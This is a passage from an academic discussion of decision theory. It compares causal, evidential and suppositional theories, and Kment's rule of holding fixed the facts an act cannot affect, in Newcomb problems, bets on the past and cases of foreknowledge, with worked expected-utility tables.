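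A two-boxer has good reason to prefer the second diagnosis. The chancy bet has the structure of an ordinary Newcomb problem, in which two-boxers also do worse on average than one-boxers. Someone who rejects A1 because of its average result should, by the same reasoning, take one box. But a causal decision theorist who accepts A1 can no longer say that Alice should avoid Bet 1 because people who take it lose. The theorist has to rely entirely on the claim that winning is impossible, and the intuition that Ahmed reported from seminars and pubs may not have been about impossibility.

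### An ordinary predictor as a lottery

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that an ordinary predictor amounts to a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. SDT escaped this argument because those two states do not specify what is in the opaque box. The finer states that helped with Betting on the Past 3 might seem to revive the argument. If the states specify both whether the predictor is right and whether the million is in the box, each of the four states is compatible with only one act. Excluding the incompatible pairs of acts and states then gives the same values as EDT and favours one-boxing.

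But the agent can influence whether the predictor is right. If the million is in the box, one-boxing would make the forecast correct and two-boxing would make it wrong, so the forecast's accuracy cannot be part of a state that is independent of her acts. If she cannot influence the laws, as Sandgren and Williamson hold, the truth of a deterministic theory can be part of such a state. So a causal decision theorist can divide P according to whether the theory is true without having to divide the contents of the box according to whether the forecast is accurate.

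### Excluding outcomes that a predictor rules out

SDT excludes any pair that breaks the laws, but Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether there are other reasons to exclude a pair. They mention an oracle who tells a soldier that he will die in tomorrow's battle, and a gambler who knows that God has foreordained that she will lose. Someone who thinks these agents should ignore the outcomes that the oracle or God rules out can add those outcomes to the list of exclusions. Without that addition, SDT gives the same advice as CDT in such cases.

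Ahmed's case of the merchant's coin illustrates what this addition could achieve, although Sandgren and Williamson do not apply their theory to it. Suppose Death cannot be wrong about anyone who chooses a city, and the agent excludes every pair in which she chooses a city and escapes him. Death cannot foresee how the coin lands, so the agent excludes no pairs when she evaluates tossing it.

| | CDT, with even credences | With the exclusions |
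|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 50 | 0 |
| Damascus | 50 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | 49 | 49 |

The agent now buys the coin, as most people think she should. But the same policy would lead her to take one box when Newcomb's predictor cannot err, since the only outcomes left are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. If she uses the certainty test, the policy also fails as soon as Death is slightly fallible. Escaping him is then possible, so no pair is excluded, and one of the cities is again worth at least 50. The intuition in favour of the coin persists when Death makes one mistake in a million, so the exclusions do not seem to capture its source.

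### Knowledge that comes from the future

The entry in Death's book does not depend on where the agent goes, but an oracle's report can depend on what the agent does, and this difference matters for exclusion. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow reserves the word "foreknowledge" for knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. A time traveller who saw the battle has such knowledge. Her report can depend on what the soldier does, so if he treats it as fixed while comparing his options, he may be holding fixed something he can influence.

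The pauper's problem shows how this can go wrong. A pauper must fight tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. His chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it. An oracle tells him he will survive. Survival is worth 10 to him, and his savings are worth 1. If he excludes the outcomes in which he dies, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11, so he keeps his money.

Gallow considers this fatalistic. The pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he will survive whatever he does. If he is going to buy the armour, it will probably be what saves him. Gallow's version of CDT therefore supposes that an act the pauper does not perform would have had its usual chances. Writing b for his credence that he will buy,

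U(buy) = 9 + b

U(don't buy) = 11 − 9b

CDT recommends buying if b is above 0.2 and keeping his savings otherwise, so it recommends whichever act he is sufficiently confident of performing. Gallow regards this dependence on self-prediction as a defect, but not a new one, because ordinary predictions also lead to it. For example, if someone's fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted he would go, CDT recommends that he go wherever he expects to go.

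Gallow thinks that other cases count against particular accounts of what would happen if the agent acted differently, not against CDT itself. Suppose an agent is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 for heads and loses $50 for tails, and an oracle says that the coin will land tails. A version of CDT that uses only the chance of each result values the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 and recommends it, which is bad advice. Because betting has no influence on the coin, Gallow holds the result fixed as well as the chance. If the coin will land tails, it would land tails if she bet, so the bet is worth −50. CDT then correctly rejects the bet without excluding any worlds.

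These replies support Gallow's claim that foreknowledge poses no new problem for CDT, if one accepts his account of counterfactuals. They do not remove the old problem, and the fact that other cases are just as unstable will do little to reassure anyone who thinks the pauper should simply save his money.

### The rules of Hitchcock and Stern

Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern change when or how an agent uses foreknowledge. Both use causal models and treat a choice as an intervention, meaning an act whose causes lie outside the rest of the model. Hitchcock developed his proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015) for cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. Ordinarily, an agent who follows CDT updates her credences on all her evidence and then supposes that she performs an act. On Hitchcock's rule, she supposes the act before updating on her evidence.

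Gallow objects with a case in which an agent and her sister each have a Christmas present, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent must put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and an oracle tells her that the gift with the sticker contains the toy. On Hitchcock's rule, she supposes that the sticker is on her own gift, then updates on what the oracle said and becomes certain that she will get the toy. If she instead supposes that the sticker is on her sister's gift, she becomes certain that she will get the coal. The rule therefore requires her to put the sticker on her own gift, although the sticker has no effect on what is inside.

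Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, uses an example from Nevin Climenhaga to identify a similar fault. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if it is still standing. The agent sees in an infallible crystal ball that her own door will be down tomorrow. She can kick it down herself, which would hurt her foot. Suppose a burglary is worth −10,000 to her, the pain is worth −1, and only the burglar or her kick could bring the door down. On Hitchcock's rule, kicking is worth −0.001 × 10,000 − 1 = −11, because the kick explains the broken door and the chance of a burglary remains one in 1,000. Not kicking is worth −10,000. The rule therefore recommends kicking, even though the kick has no effect on whether the burglar comes.

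Stern proposes updating on an intervention that brings about the foreknown fact. The agent reasons as if something independent of both her kick and the burglar will bring the door down. The broken door is then not evidence of a burglary, so not kicking is worth −10 and kicking is worth −11. In general, this method prevents foreknowledge from creating misleading correlations between an act and things it does not cause. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern traces these correlations to a gap in the standard theory of causal models. The theory's main axiom does not guarantee that a choice is independent of what it does not cause once the agent has evidence about the choice's effects.

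A drawback of Stern's rule is that it also hides effects that the act does have. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone that his lungs will blacken. Stern thinks this person may as well smoke, since his lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow replies that if nothing except smoking is likely to blacken them, smoking will probably be what kills him. Gallow also gives an example in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and an oracle says that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds this fact fixed while supposing that she takes the $1, she still ends up $100 richer, so Stern's rule permits her to take the $1.

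Exclusion gives the right advice in that case, because taking the $1 conflicts with what the oracle said. But suppose the oracle says instead that she will take the $1. If she excludes every pair that conflicts with this, taking the $100 has no states left, and SDT forbids it. Gallow thinks she should obviously take the $100. He compares her to someone who knows he will oversleep and miss an important meeting, but cannot use that knowledge as an excuse for staying in bed. Rational deliberation can destroy such knowledge, because reaching for the $100 gives her evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered its prediction.

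SDT has the same difficulty even without an oracle. If the agent were certain that the past and the laws determined that she would take the $1, every pair that included taking the $100 would break the laws, so SDT would forbid her to take the $100.

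## A Newcomb problem in which the choice is predetermined

In an ordinary Newcomb problem, SDT recommends two-boxing because the predictor could err without breaking the laws of nature. Kment describes a version in which this is impossible. The agent is certain that facts she cannot affect, including some about the past and the laws, guarantee that the prediction is correct and that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she takes only that box and nothing if she takes both. The predictor might, for example, have calculated her choice from the laws and yesterday's complete state of the world.

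The possible contents of the box still determine what each act would bring about, so they still serve as dependency hypotheses. But each one now rules out one of the acts.

| | The million is there | The box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 (excluded) |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 (excluded) | $1,000 |

Only one state remains for each act, and its renormalised credence is 1:

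U_R(one-boxing) = 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

U_R(two-boxing) = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

SDT therefore recommends one-boxing, whatever the agent expects to do. Suppose she is 99.9% confident that she will take both boxes, and so 99.9% confident that the opaque box is empty. CDT values one-boxing at 1,000 and two-boxing at 2,000, but SDT still values one-boxing at 1,000,000.

This result does not depend on the details of SDT. If a theory averages the outcomes of each act and gives no weight to the two excluded cells, only one outcome is left for each act. A theory that averages outcomes can therefore recommend two-boxing only if it gives weight to an outcome that the agent is certain will not occur. Sandgren and Williamson count SDT's ability to distinguish Newcomb's problem from Ahmed's bet on the past as an advantage, but SDT cannot distinguish them here. Two-boxing pays more in both columns, as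 Bet 1 does for Alice, and in both cases the laws rule out the outcomes that make the comparison favour these options.

### Cells with no utility

Solomon (2018), in *Decision*, raised the more basic question of what utility impossible cells could have. Solomon's table for Ahmed's bets allows that the choice may not be predetermined. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world determined that the agent takes Bet 2.

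| | Past determines Bet 2 (P true) | Past determines Bet 1 (P false) | Choice not predetermined (P false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | | −$10 |

The blank cells represent impossible combinations. Solomon assumes that the laws necessitate what happens, so there is no possible world in which the past determines that the agent will take Bet 2 but she takes Bet 1. These cells therefore have no outcome to which the agent could assign a utility.

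If the reasoning for two-boxing is right, it seems that the blank cells cannot be given a weight of zero. CDT uses the agent's plain credence in any state she cannot influence, and she cannot influence what the past determines. If her credence that it determines Bet 2 is 0.3, the first column must have a weight of 0.3 in the value of Bet 1. Solomon calls this weight a causal probability. Bet 1 has no utility in that column to multiply by the weight, so its expected utility is undefined. The same is true for any credence above zero.

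One might object that states should not mention the agent's own acts. Solomon answers that such states are harmless if the choice is not predetermined. Suppose one state is "I will take both boxes". If the agent took only one box, she would cause this state not to obtain, so the combination of this state and taking one box has a causal probability of zero. But if a past state determines her choice, she can't cause that state not to have obtained.

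In the 2018 talk, the problem arises only if the agent cares about something that depends on whether her choice is predetermined. Solomon later extended it to every decision in which the choice might be predetermined, including the standard Newcomb problem. The extension assumes that an act's expected utility does not depend on how finely the agent divides the states. So if the expected utility is undefined when the states specify what the past determines, it is also undefined when the states are less detailed. Sandgren and Williamson need not accept this, because they allow only dependency hypotheses as states, and these specify only what each act would bring about.

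### Three ways out

Solomon describes three ways to make expected utility defined again, each with a drawback. The agent can assume that her choice is not predetermined, give the impossible combinations no weight, or find a utility for them.

If she always assumes that her choice is not predetermined, two-boxing remains the right choice in every Newcomb problem, however strongly she believes in determinism. Solomon thinks Joyce is committed to this approach, as are theories that treat a choice as an intervention. But she must then ignore her evidence. Only the last column of the table above remains, so she takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar. She does this even if she is 99% confident that her choice is predetermined, in which case Bet 2 would be likely to win.

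Solomon's talk defends the assumption by treating it as a decision of its own, about whether to include predetermination in the table:

- If the first choice is not predetermined, leaving the possibility out makes the agent's credences more accurate.
- If it is predetermined whatever she thinks, it does not matter how she deliberates.
- If the past determines it through her deliberation, the past has also determined her decision about the table.

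In the last case, she needs a further decision about how to represent that decision, and so on without end. Solomon concludes that she can stop the regress only by assuming that none of these decisions is predetermined through deliberation. This is a weak defence against someone with good evidence for determinism, because it was supposed to justify that assumption for the first decision and instead relies on it for the later ones.

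The online discussion *Decision theory when you can't make decisions* argues more simply that if a person could not have decided otherwise, there is no point in asking what she should decide. Even slight doubt that her choice is predetermined is therefore a reason to consider only the case in which she is free. But this reasoning would also lead someone who is nearly certain of determinism to bet a fortune against it, as in Kment's objection to Joyce.

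The second solution is to give the impossible combinations a causal probability of zero and redistribute their weight. SDT does this in the simplest way, by scaling up the remaining credences proportionally. The drawback, as already seen, is that the agent can no longer rely on the usual reasoning for two-boxing.

Solomon considers whether that reasoning could be preserved by a different method of redistribution, one that keeps the total weight on each forecast constant. Suppose the agent is certain that her choice is predetermined, thinks either choice equally likely, and faces a predictor who is right 99% of the time but could have erred. To evaluate one-boxing, she removes the states in which the past determines two-boxing. She moves their weight to states with the same forecast, half to those in which the past determines one-boxing and half to those in which her choice is open. The weight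 on the million being in the box therefore stays at 0.5, so two-boxing is worth 501,000 and one-boxing 500,000.

This method has two defects. It gives a weight of 0.25 to the possibility that her choice is not predetermined, although she is certain that it is. It also supports two-boxing only when the payoffs depend solely on her act and the forecast. Suppose she will receive an extra $2,000 if the past determined that she would one-box. She cannot influence what the past determined, and taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more in every state, so the usual reasoning still favours two-boxing. But the states that determine one-boxing have a weight of 0.75 when she evaluates one-boxing and no weight when she evaluates two-boxing. This makes one-boxing worth 501,500, while two-boxing is worth 501,000. Solomon uses a "Bonus Newcomb Problem" to make a general argument of this kind, and Elga compares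 his own proof to it.

The third option is to assign impossible outcomes the utilities of the nearest worlds where the acts occur, as Lewis's theory does. This still recommends two-boxing in the predetermined problem, but it also recommends Bet 1 to Alice. Solomon points out that it considers what would happen if the agent acted against the determining past, instead of what will happen if she does. It is unclear why she should care what would happen in such a world if she is certain that it is not actual.

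### When the predictor could have erred

In the 2022 reply to Sandgren and Williamson, Solomon doubts that SDT always recommends two-boxing. The predetermined problem with a guaranteed forecast justifies that doubt. Restricting the states to dependency hypotheses does not help in this problem, because the excluded pairs appear as soon as the agent divides the possibilities by what is in the box.

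The restriction does help if the past settles the choice but the predictor could have erred. With credences of 0.5 in each choice and a 99% reliable predictor, the finer states are:

| Act the past determines | Contents of the box | Credence | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | The million | 0.495 | $1,000,000 | Excluded |
| One-boxing | Nothing | 0.005 | $0 | Excluded |
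| Two-boxing | The million | 0.005 | Excluded | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | Nothing | 0.495 | Excluded | $1,000 |

If the agent could use these four states, SDT would value one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, as EDT does. Sandgren and Williamson can reject these states. Each act's payoff depends only on the contents of the box, so the first two columns of the table contain more detail than a dependency hypothesis needs. If the states specify only the contents, no pair of act and state is certain to break the laws, and SDT values one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000.

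Their answer to Ahmed's lottery was stronger because the agent there can influence whether the predictor is right. Here she cannot influence which act the past determines, so the only objection to these finer states is that they are unnecessary. That objection no longer applies if someone promises her one cent on condition that the past determined two-boxing, whichever act she performs. As in Betting on the Past 3, the cent turns the finer states into separate dependency hypotheses and reverses SDT's advice, in this case from two-boxing to one-boxing.

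A defender of SDT could prevent this switch by always using the finer states, but SDT would then recommend one-boxing to nearly everyone, not only to committed determinists. Suppose an agent thinks that each act is equally likely if her choice is predetermined, and has a credence of 0.5 that the million is there if her choice is open. SDT then recommends one-boxing once her credence in predetermination exceeds about 0.002, and very few educated people could rule out determinism with that much confidence.

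The defender therefore has to choose between a theory that is sensitive to irrelevant payments and one that no longer recommends two-boxing in most ordinary Newcomb problems. The first seems better for someone who wants to preserve CDT's usual advice, but it needs a principle for ignoring the cent.

### Elga's theorem and excluded pairs

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* lists SDT among the theories that reject causal dominance in special cases but keep it in many others. Elga's theorem implies that no suppositional theory can always recommend both affirming a well-supported deterministic theory D and taking the dominant option in the problem about the world of 1900. Whether the theorem applies to SDT depends on how the agent chooses her states.

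The renormalised credences themselves meet Elga's conditions, since for each act SDT gives the remaining states weights that add up to 1, then combines each state with that act. The credences differ from one act to another, but this doesn't matter because EDT's do too.

But the theorem also requires the agent to use the same rule in every decision. Elga notes that a theory based on dependency hypotheses satisfies this condition only if the hypotheses for different decisions always lead to the same suppositions. In SDT, the hypotheses may lead to different suppositions because they depend on what the agent cares about.

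Take an agent whose credence in D is 0.9, and let H be the proposition that the world of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. Her credence in H is 0.5, independent of D. The truth of H is worth 1,000,000 to her in the second problem, and keeping her hand down is worth 1,000. If she uses the certainty test, the values are:

| States used in SDT | Affirm D | Deny D | Raise hand in the 1900 problem | Keep hand down in the 1900 problem |
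|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and its negation in the first problem, H and its negation in the second | 0.90 | 0.10 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| All four combinations of D and H in both problems | 0.82 | 0.18 | 909,091 | 91,909 |

The first row assumes one of the law-abiding repairs, which make D independent of the agent's act. Without such a repair, as both Elga and Kment observe, SDT does not give the right answer about D. The certainty test excludes nothing in this row, because the agent is not certain of D. SDT then recommends both acts that Elga finds attractive. No single rule for supposing an act can leave her credence in D unchanged in the first problem and her credence in H unchanged in the second, so SDT avoids the theorem by using a different rule for each.

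In the second row, she excludes cases where D and H are both true and she keeps her hand down, and cases where D is true, H is false and she raises it. She now uses one rule throughout, so the theorem applies and she has to give up one of the two verdicts. She still affirms D, but she raises her hand in the 1900 problem, forgoing the dominant option. Her credence in H is 0.91 supposing she raises her hand and 0.09 supposing she keeps it down. Causal decision theorists normally require this credence to be the same on both suppositions, since she is certain that she cannot influence H.

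Fusco also lets the agent evaluate her acts differently in the two problems, but explains this by a change in her credences during deliberation, whereas SDT explains it by a change in the states. Elga thinks a theory whose suppositions vary with context is worth exploring, but warns that it would have to cover decisions that combine both problems. SDT does cover them, since payoffs that depend on both D and H require all four states. But adding a one-cent prize for speaking truly about D would then reverse SDT's advice in the 1900 problem, where a million is at stake.

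McNamara's contextual theory has the same difficulty in the predetermined Newcomb problem. If the only salient question is what is in the box, the agent holds the contents fixed and takes both boxes. If she also asks whether the laws hold, she has the same credences as in EDT, as Alice did, and takes one box.

### A common cause of choice and forecast

In the predetermined problem, the choice and the forecast both follow from the same past, which raises the question of whether a common cause is enough to justify one-boxing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, examines this question with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on its causes. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, traits such as age and education influence both the forecast and the choice, as does the decision theory the agent follows, which the predictor might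 detect from her eye movements or neural activity. The choice does not influence the forecast.

In this model, the background factors together determine everything about an agent, including her choice. To find out what would happen if the agent chose differently, Sjölander deletes the equation for her choice and sets the choice directly, leaving the forecast unchanged. An act that the background factors rule out can therefore still have a definite result.

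Sjölander compares decision theories by the average payoff if a policy-maker made a whole population follow one of them. Suppose the agents have accurate beliefs and the predictor is reliable enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains the smaller prize but loses Δ times the larger one, so it does better if

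Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the forecast depends only on traits that the policy leaves unchanged, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000 per person. If the forecast always follows the decision theory, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. On this measure, then, a common cause favours one-boxing only if changing people's decision theory would also change the forecast.

The predetermined problem resembles the second case if the forecast would still be guaranteed correct under the policy. This is a good reason to teach people EDT before the predictor examines them. But two-boxers already accept that a disposition to one-box can be worth acquiring in advance. The dispute over excluded outcomes is about what an agent should do once the forecast exists, which Sjölander's measure does not show.

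### Accepting one-boxing

Sandgren and Williamson could accept that one-boxing is correct when the laws guarantee the forecast. They already allow for exceptions to two-boxing when they discuss a vague threshold. They suggest that if an agent is 98% confident that winning $1,001,000 would break the laws, it may be indeterminate whether she should take both boxes.

The case for accepting the exception is that the one-boxer loses nothing that her past and the laws of nature allowed her to have. When she finds the million, a two-boxer will say that she could have had another $1,000, but that result was ruled out. A causal decision theorist who tells Alice to ignore such results has no obvious reason to count this one.

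Kment also gives an argument for two-boxing, adapted from Nozick, that appeals to what the agent would do if she were better informed. If she knew what was in the box, she would take both boxes whether it was full or empty, so it seems she should take both without knowing. SDT blocks this argument in the predetermined problem, because if she learned that the million was there, the only remaining state would rule out her taking both, and SDT would forbid two-boxing.

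That is hard to accept when the agent can see the million and another $1,000 beside it, since she could surely reach for both. A defender of SDT can reply, as Gallow does about foreknowledge, that reaching for both would give her good evidence that the forecast was not guaranteed, so she would no longer have to exclude taking both. This reply is plausible for an open box, but it does not help the two-boxer when the box is closed, because reaching for both would then be evidence only that the box is empty.

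Solomon holds that philosophers introduced CDT to make sense of the intuition that one should take both boxes, so they should not defend or revise that intuition merely to fit an account of causation. Many people still have the intuition when the predictor is perfect. The main question is whether they should keep it when a mistaken prediction would also violate the laws of nature. Kment thinks they should not, because the agent should evaluate each act by assuming that it is compatible with everything she cannot affect.

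## Kment's rule that an act must fit the facts it cannot affect

Kment builds this assumption into a theory that restricts the possible worlds for a different reason than SDT does. Sandgren and Williamson keep the idea that an act matters for what it would bring about, but Kment gives it up. In Kment's theory, causation matters because it determines which facts the agent should hold fixed.

### Facts a decision does not affect

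Kment motivates the change with a case in which an agent and her colleague Mary each have a button. The first press of either button will cause a government department to improve the world the next morning, and later presses have no effect. The agent's button will disappear at 8 p.m., and she is certain that Mary will press hers soon afterwards. If the agent presses, her act will cause the improvement, and if she doesn't, Mary's will. She doesn't care who causes it, so she has no reason to press.

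A theory that ranked acts by the value of what they cause would wrongly recommend that she press. A causal decision theorist can avoid this by using counterfactuals, since the world would improve whatever the agent did. But a theory that uses such counterfactuals recommends Bet 1 to Alice. Kment therefore doubts that there is any acceptable version of the principle that one should choose the act with the best expected effects.

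The alternative starts from the facts that a decision does not affect. A fact is unaffected if it is distinct from each of the agent's acts and if neither her intention nor her lack of a different intention is among its causes, however remote. Unless causation runs backwards, the unaffected facts include the laws and the whole past. They can also include future facts, such as Mary's pressing her button. Kment's central principle, Fixity, is that an agent who is certain that something is an unaffected fact should remain certain of it when she supposes any of her acts.

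Determinism makes this notion hard to define. If determinism is true, the laws and yesterday's complete state entail tomorrow's, and the laws and tomorrow's complete state entail yesterday's. A complete description of the laws and yesterday is then true in exactly the same possible worlds as a complete description of the laws and tomorrow, although a decision today can affect only tomorrow. Kment answers that whether a decision affects a fact depends on what the fact is about, not just on the possible worlds where it holds.

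### The formula

Two things are compossible if both can hold together. Suppose that the agent is certain that each of her acts is compossible with the unaffected facts. Let b be a background state, a complete description of how the unaffected facts might be. Kment considers only cases in which b and an act together guarantee one outcome. Someone who knew which background state was actual would know what each act would lead to, and Kment thinks the agent should defer to such a person as far as she can. Because she doesn't know the background state, she averages over the possibilities:

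U(A) = Σ C(b) × u(A, b)

Under determinism, this formula is incomplete. Each background state is compossible with only one act, so the other acts have no outcome in it. Write ◇A for the proposition that A is compossible with the unaffected facts. Kment's general rule is

U(A) = Σ C(b | ◇A) × u(A, b)

The agent evaluates each act on the assumption that it fits the facts she cannot affect.

When an act does not fit the facts it cannot affect, CDT still evaluates it, using the closest worlds where the agent performs it. Kment objects that someone who knew those facts could evaluate the act this way only by considering worlds where some of them are false, which violates Fixity. This is a good reason not to use the closest worlds, but not a reason to average only over the background states that fit the act. Kment defends that further step mainly by its results.

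### The two bets under the rule

Fixity alone gives the popular answer to Betting on the Past. Alice is certain that, as a matter of law, P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. She can't affect this connection, so she holds it fixed. When she supposes that she takes Bet 1, she becomes certain that P is false, and the bet is worth −1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth 1.

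In Betting on the Laws, affirming D is worth C(D | ◇affirm) and denying it is worth C(not-D | ◇deny). If D is independent of whether each act fits the unaffected facts, the physicist with a credence of 0.9 in D gets values of 0.9 and 0.1 and should affirm it. But D need not be independent of this, and Kment gives an example in which the rule recommends denial. A random device has chosen which of three blackboards carries a true message, with the following chances:

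| Message | Credence | Affirm D | Deny D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true, and the past determines that she denies it | 0.6 | Excluded | 0 |
| D is true, and the past determines that she affirms it | 0.1 | 1 | Excluded |
| D is false, and she has a one in seven chance of affirming it | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

U(affirm) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25

U(deny) = 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.33

Under the rule, she should deny D even though her credence in it is 0.7. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. When she supposes that she affirms D, she must discard the message that rules out her affirming it. The third message was three times as likely as the second, and supposing an act shouldn't change that ratio, because she can't affect which message is true.

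This advice conflicts with a principle that Ahmed used against CDT. According to the principle, an agent choosing between two bets with the same prizes, on propositions she cannot affect, should bet on the more probable proposition. Kment gives a convincing counterexample in which Alice bets on P by raising her hand and against P by lowering it, for equal prizes. However probable P is, she should not bet on it, because raising her hand guarantees that P is false.

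The counterexample refutes the principle, but it doesn't make the advice about the blackboards much easier to accept. Of the people in that situation who affirm D, 70% are right, compared with 30% of those who deny it. The problem can also affect the original physicist. Suppose her credence in D is 0.9, both acts would be open to her if D were false, and she is 99% confident that she will affirm D whether or not it is true. D is then false in most of the cases in which she could deny it. Denying D is worth 0.1 / 0.109, or about 0.92, while affirming it is worth about 0.90. The rule favours affirming D only if she is between about 1.2% and 98.8% confident that she will affirm it. So Kment's rule does better than CDT with small miracles, which always favours denial, but self-prediction can still reverse its advice.

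### Two Newcomb problems

Kment's rule divides Newcomb problems according to whether unaffected facts settle the choice. Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time and an agent who thinks she is equally likely to perform either act:

| | Unaffected facts settle her choice | Unaffected facts leave both acts open |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the million when evaluating one-boxing | 0.99 | 0.5 |
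| Credence in the million when evaluating two-boxing | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Value of one-boxing | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | 11,000 | 501,000 |

If she is certain that facts she cannot affect settle her choice, one-boxing fits those facts exactly when she one-boxes. Assuming ◇A is then the same as assuming A, and the rule gives the EDT values. If she is certain that both acts fit those facts, she is already certain of ◇A, so assuming it changes nothing and the rule gives the CDT values. Both results hold whether or not she is certain that the predictor is right.

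An agent who is unsure mixes the two theories. Let S be the proposition that unaffected facts settle whether she does A, and write V for the EDT value and U_CDT for the CDT value. Then

U(A) = C(S | ◇A) × V(A | S) + C(not-S | ◇A) × U_CDT(A | not-S)

If she thinks each act equally likely given S, then with the usual prizes the rule recommends one-boxing once her credence in S exceeds about 0.002, the same threshold as for SDT with its finer states. If the opaque box could contain only $2,000, the threshold would be about 0.68.

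Committed determinists should therefore follow EDT in everyday versions of Newcomb's problem too. If a harmless habit is a sign of an illness it doesn't cause, Kment's rule implies that a determinist whose credences reflect this should avoid the habit. It also implies that she should not press the psychopath button, while someone who is certain that her choice is open should follow CDT. Kment doesn't claim to solve Egan's cases. Still, it is strange that whether to press the button should depend on the agent's view of determinism, since the usual reason for refraining has nothing to do with determinism.

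### Why dominance fails

Kment's theory gives up the principle of causal dominance. In Kment's formulation, the principle favors one act over another when the agent is certain that the truth of each state is counterfactually independent of her acts, and the favored act does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one to which she gives positive credence. Two-boxing meets these conditions in every Newcomb problem, even when the past has settled the choice.

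Kment rejects the principle for the independent reason that it also recommends Bet 1. This will persuade anyone who is sure Alice should take Bet 2, but not someone who accepts Bet 1 because it dominates.

The diagnosis is more helpful because it doesn't rely only on the verdict about Alice. An act that does better in every state is guaranteed a better average only if both acts' averages give the states the same weights. CDT uses the agent's plain credences for every act, so dominance always holds. Under Kment's rule, the weights may differ between acts. In the settled Newcomb problem, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each state, but the state with the million has a weight of 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing.

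Kment's restricted principle adds the condition that, for every state h and any two acts A and B that the agent is comparing,

C(h | ◇A) = C(h | ◇B) = C(h)

In Newcomb's problem, the condition holds when the agent is certain that both acts are open, so dominance still supports two-boxing. It fails for Alice, whose credence in P is 0 given that Bet 1 fits the unaffected facts and 1 given that Bet 2 does. The condition follows from how the rule assigns weights, so it is not an ad hoc addition to handle these cases. But it can't independently support the rule, because someone who rejects those weights has no reason to add it.

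### A sudden change in value

Kment considers the objection that a tiny difference in what the agent believes can greatly change the values of her options. Suppose she is certain that the facts she cannot affect give one of her acts a chance of 0.99, without settling which she performs. She then becomes certain that the chance is 0.999, then 0.9999, and so on. As long as any chance remains that she will do otherwise, both acts are open, and the values of one-boxing and two-boxing stay at 500,000 and 501,000. When she becomes certain that the facts settle her choice, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000.

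Kment replies that the jump comes from an equally large change in the credences that matter. Before the jump, her credence in the million is 0.5 on the assumption that one-boxing fits the unaffected facts, and also 0.5 on the assumption that two-boxing does. Afterwards, these credences are 0.99 and 0.01. If she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it fits those facts, a large change in value is to be expected.

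This reply explains the jump but relies on the step in dispute. Someone who finds the jump implausible can treat it as evidence that the agent should not evaluate her acts in this way. The rule does avoid the jump that Seidenfeld's objection exposed in SDT's certainty test, because the two parts of the mixed formula change gradually as the agent becomes more confident that unaffected facts settle her choice. But the rule gives the same verdict as CDT on Ahmed's chancy bet, where every combination is possible, so it treats an extremely unlikely win very differently from an impossible one.

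### Comparison with SDT

Kment's rule excludes combinations of acts with background states, instead of the combinations of acts with dependency hypotheses that SDT excludes. Background states describe all the unaffected facts, including those that don't matter to the payoffs, so they can show conflicts that are hidden in a dependency hypothesis. Both theories then renormalise the remaining credences separately for each act.

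The reasons for the exclusions also differ. SDT excludes a prize because pursuing it would be futile, whereas Kment excludes a world because it conflicts with facts the agent has to accept, whether or not she would be pursuing anything in it.

The theories agree about Alice's bets but differ in the cases below. In the table, SDT uses the certainty test and one of the repairs that make D independent of the physicist's act. The agent's credence in P is 0.5 wherever P appears, and the numbers are the values of the two acts in the order named.

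| Case | SDT | Kment's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three blackboards (affirm, deny) | Affirm: 0.70, 0.30 | Deny: 0.25, 0.33 |
| Newcomb with a settled choice and a fallible predictor (one box, two boxes) | Two boxes: 500,000, 501,000 | One box: 990,000, 11,000 |
| Betting on the Past 3 (Bet 1, Bet 2) | Bet 1: 4.5, −4.5 | Bet 2: −0.89, 0.89 |
| P and a biased coin (raise hand, lower hand) | Raise: 0.57, 0.43 | Lower: 0.40, 0.60 |

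The case in the last row is Kment's main argument against SDT. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of landing heads, and Alice doesn't know how it landed. If she raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, and the coin is independent of both P and her choice. Since P is true only if she lowers her hand, raising it wins only with heads and lowering it wins only with tails. Tails is more likely, so she should lower it.

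Kment argues that SDT excludes nothing here, because the laws allow each act to win and allow each to lose, and that SDT therefore recommends raising her hand, as CDT does. This is not quite right about SDT as Sandgren and Williamson define it, because it excludes combinations of acts with dependency hypotheses, not combinations of acts with prizes. The hypothesis that both acts would win is true only if P is true and the coin landed tails, and P rules out raising her hand. So when she evaluates raising her hand, SDT excludes that hypothesis. Similarly, when she evaluates lowering it, SDT excludes the hypothesis that both acts would lose.

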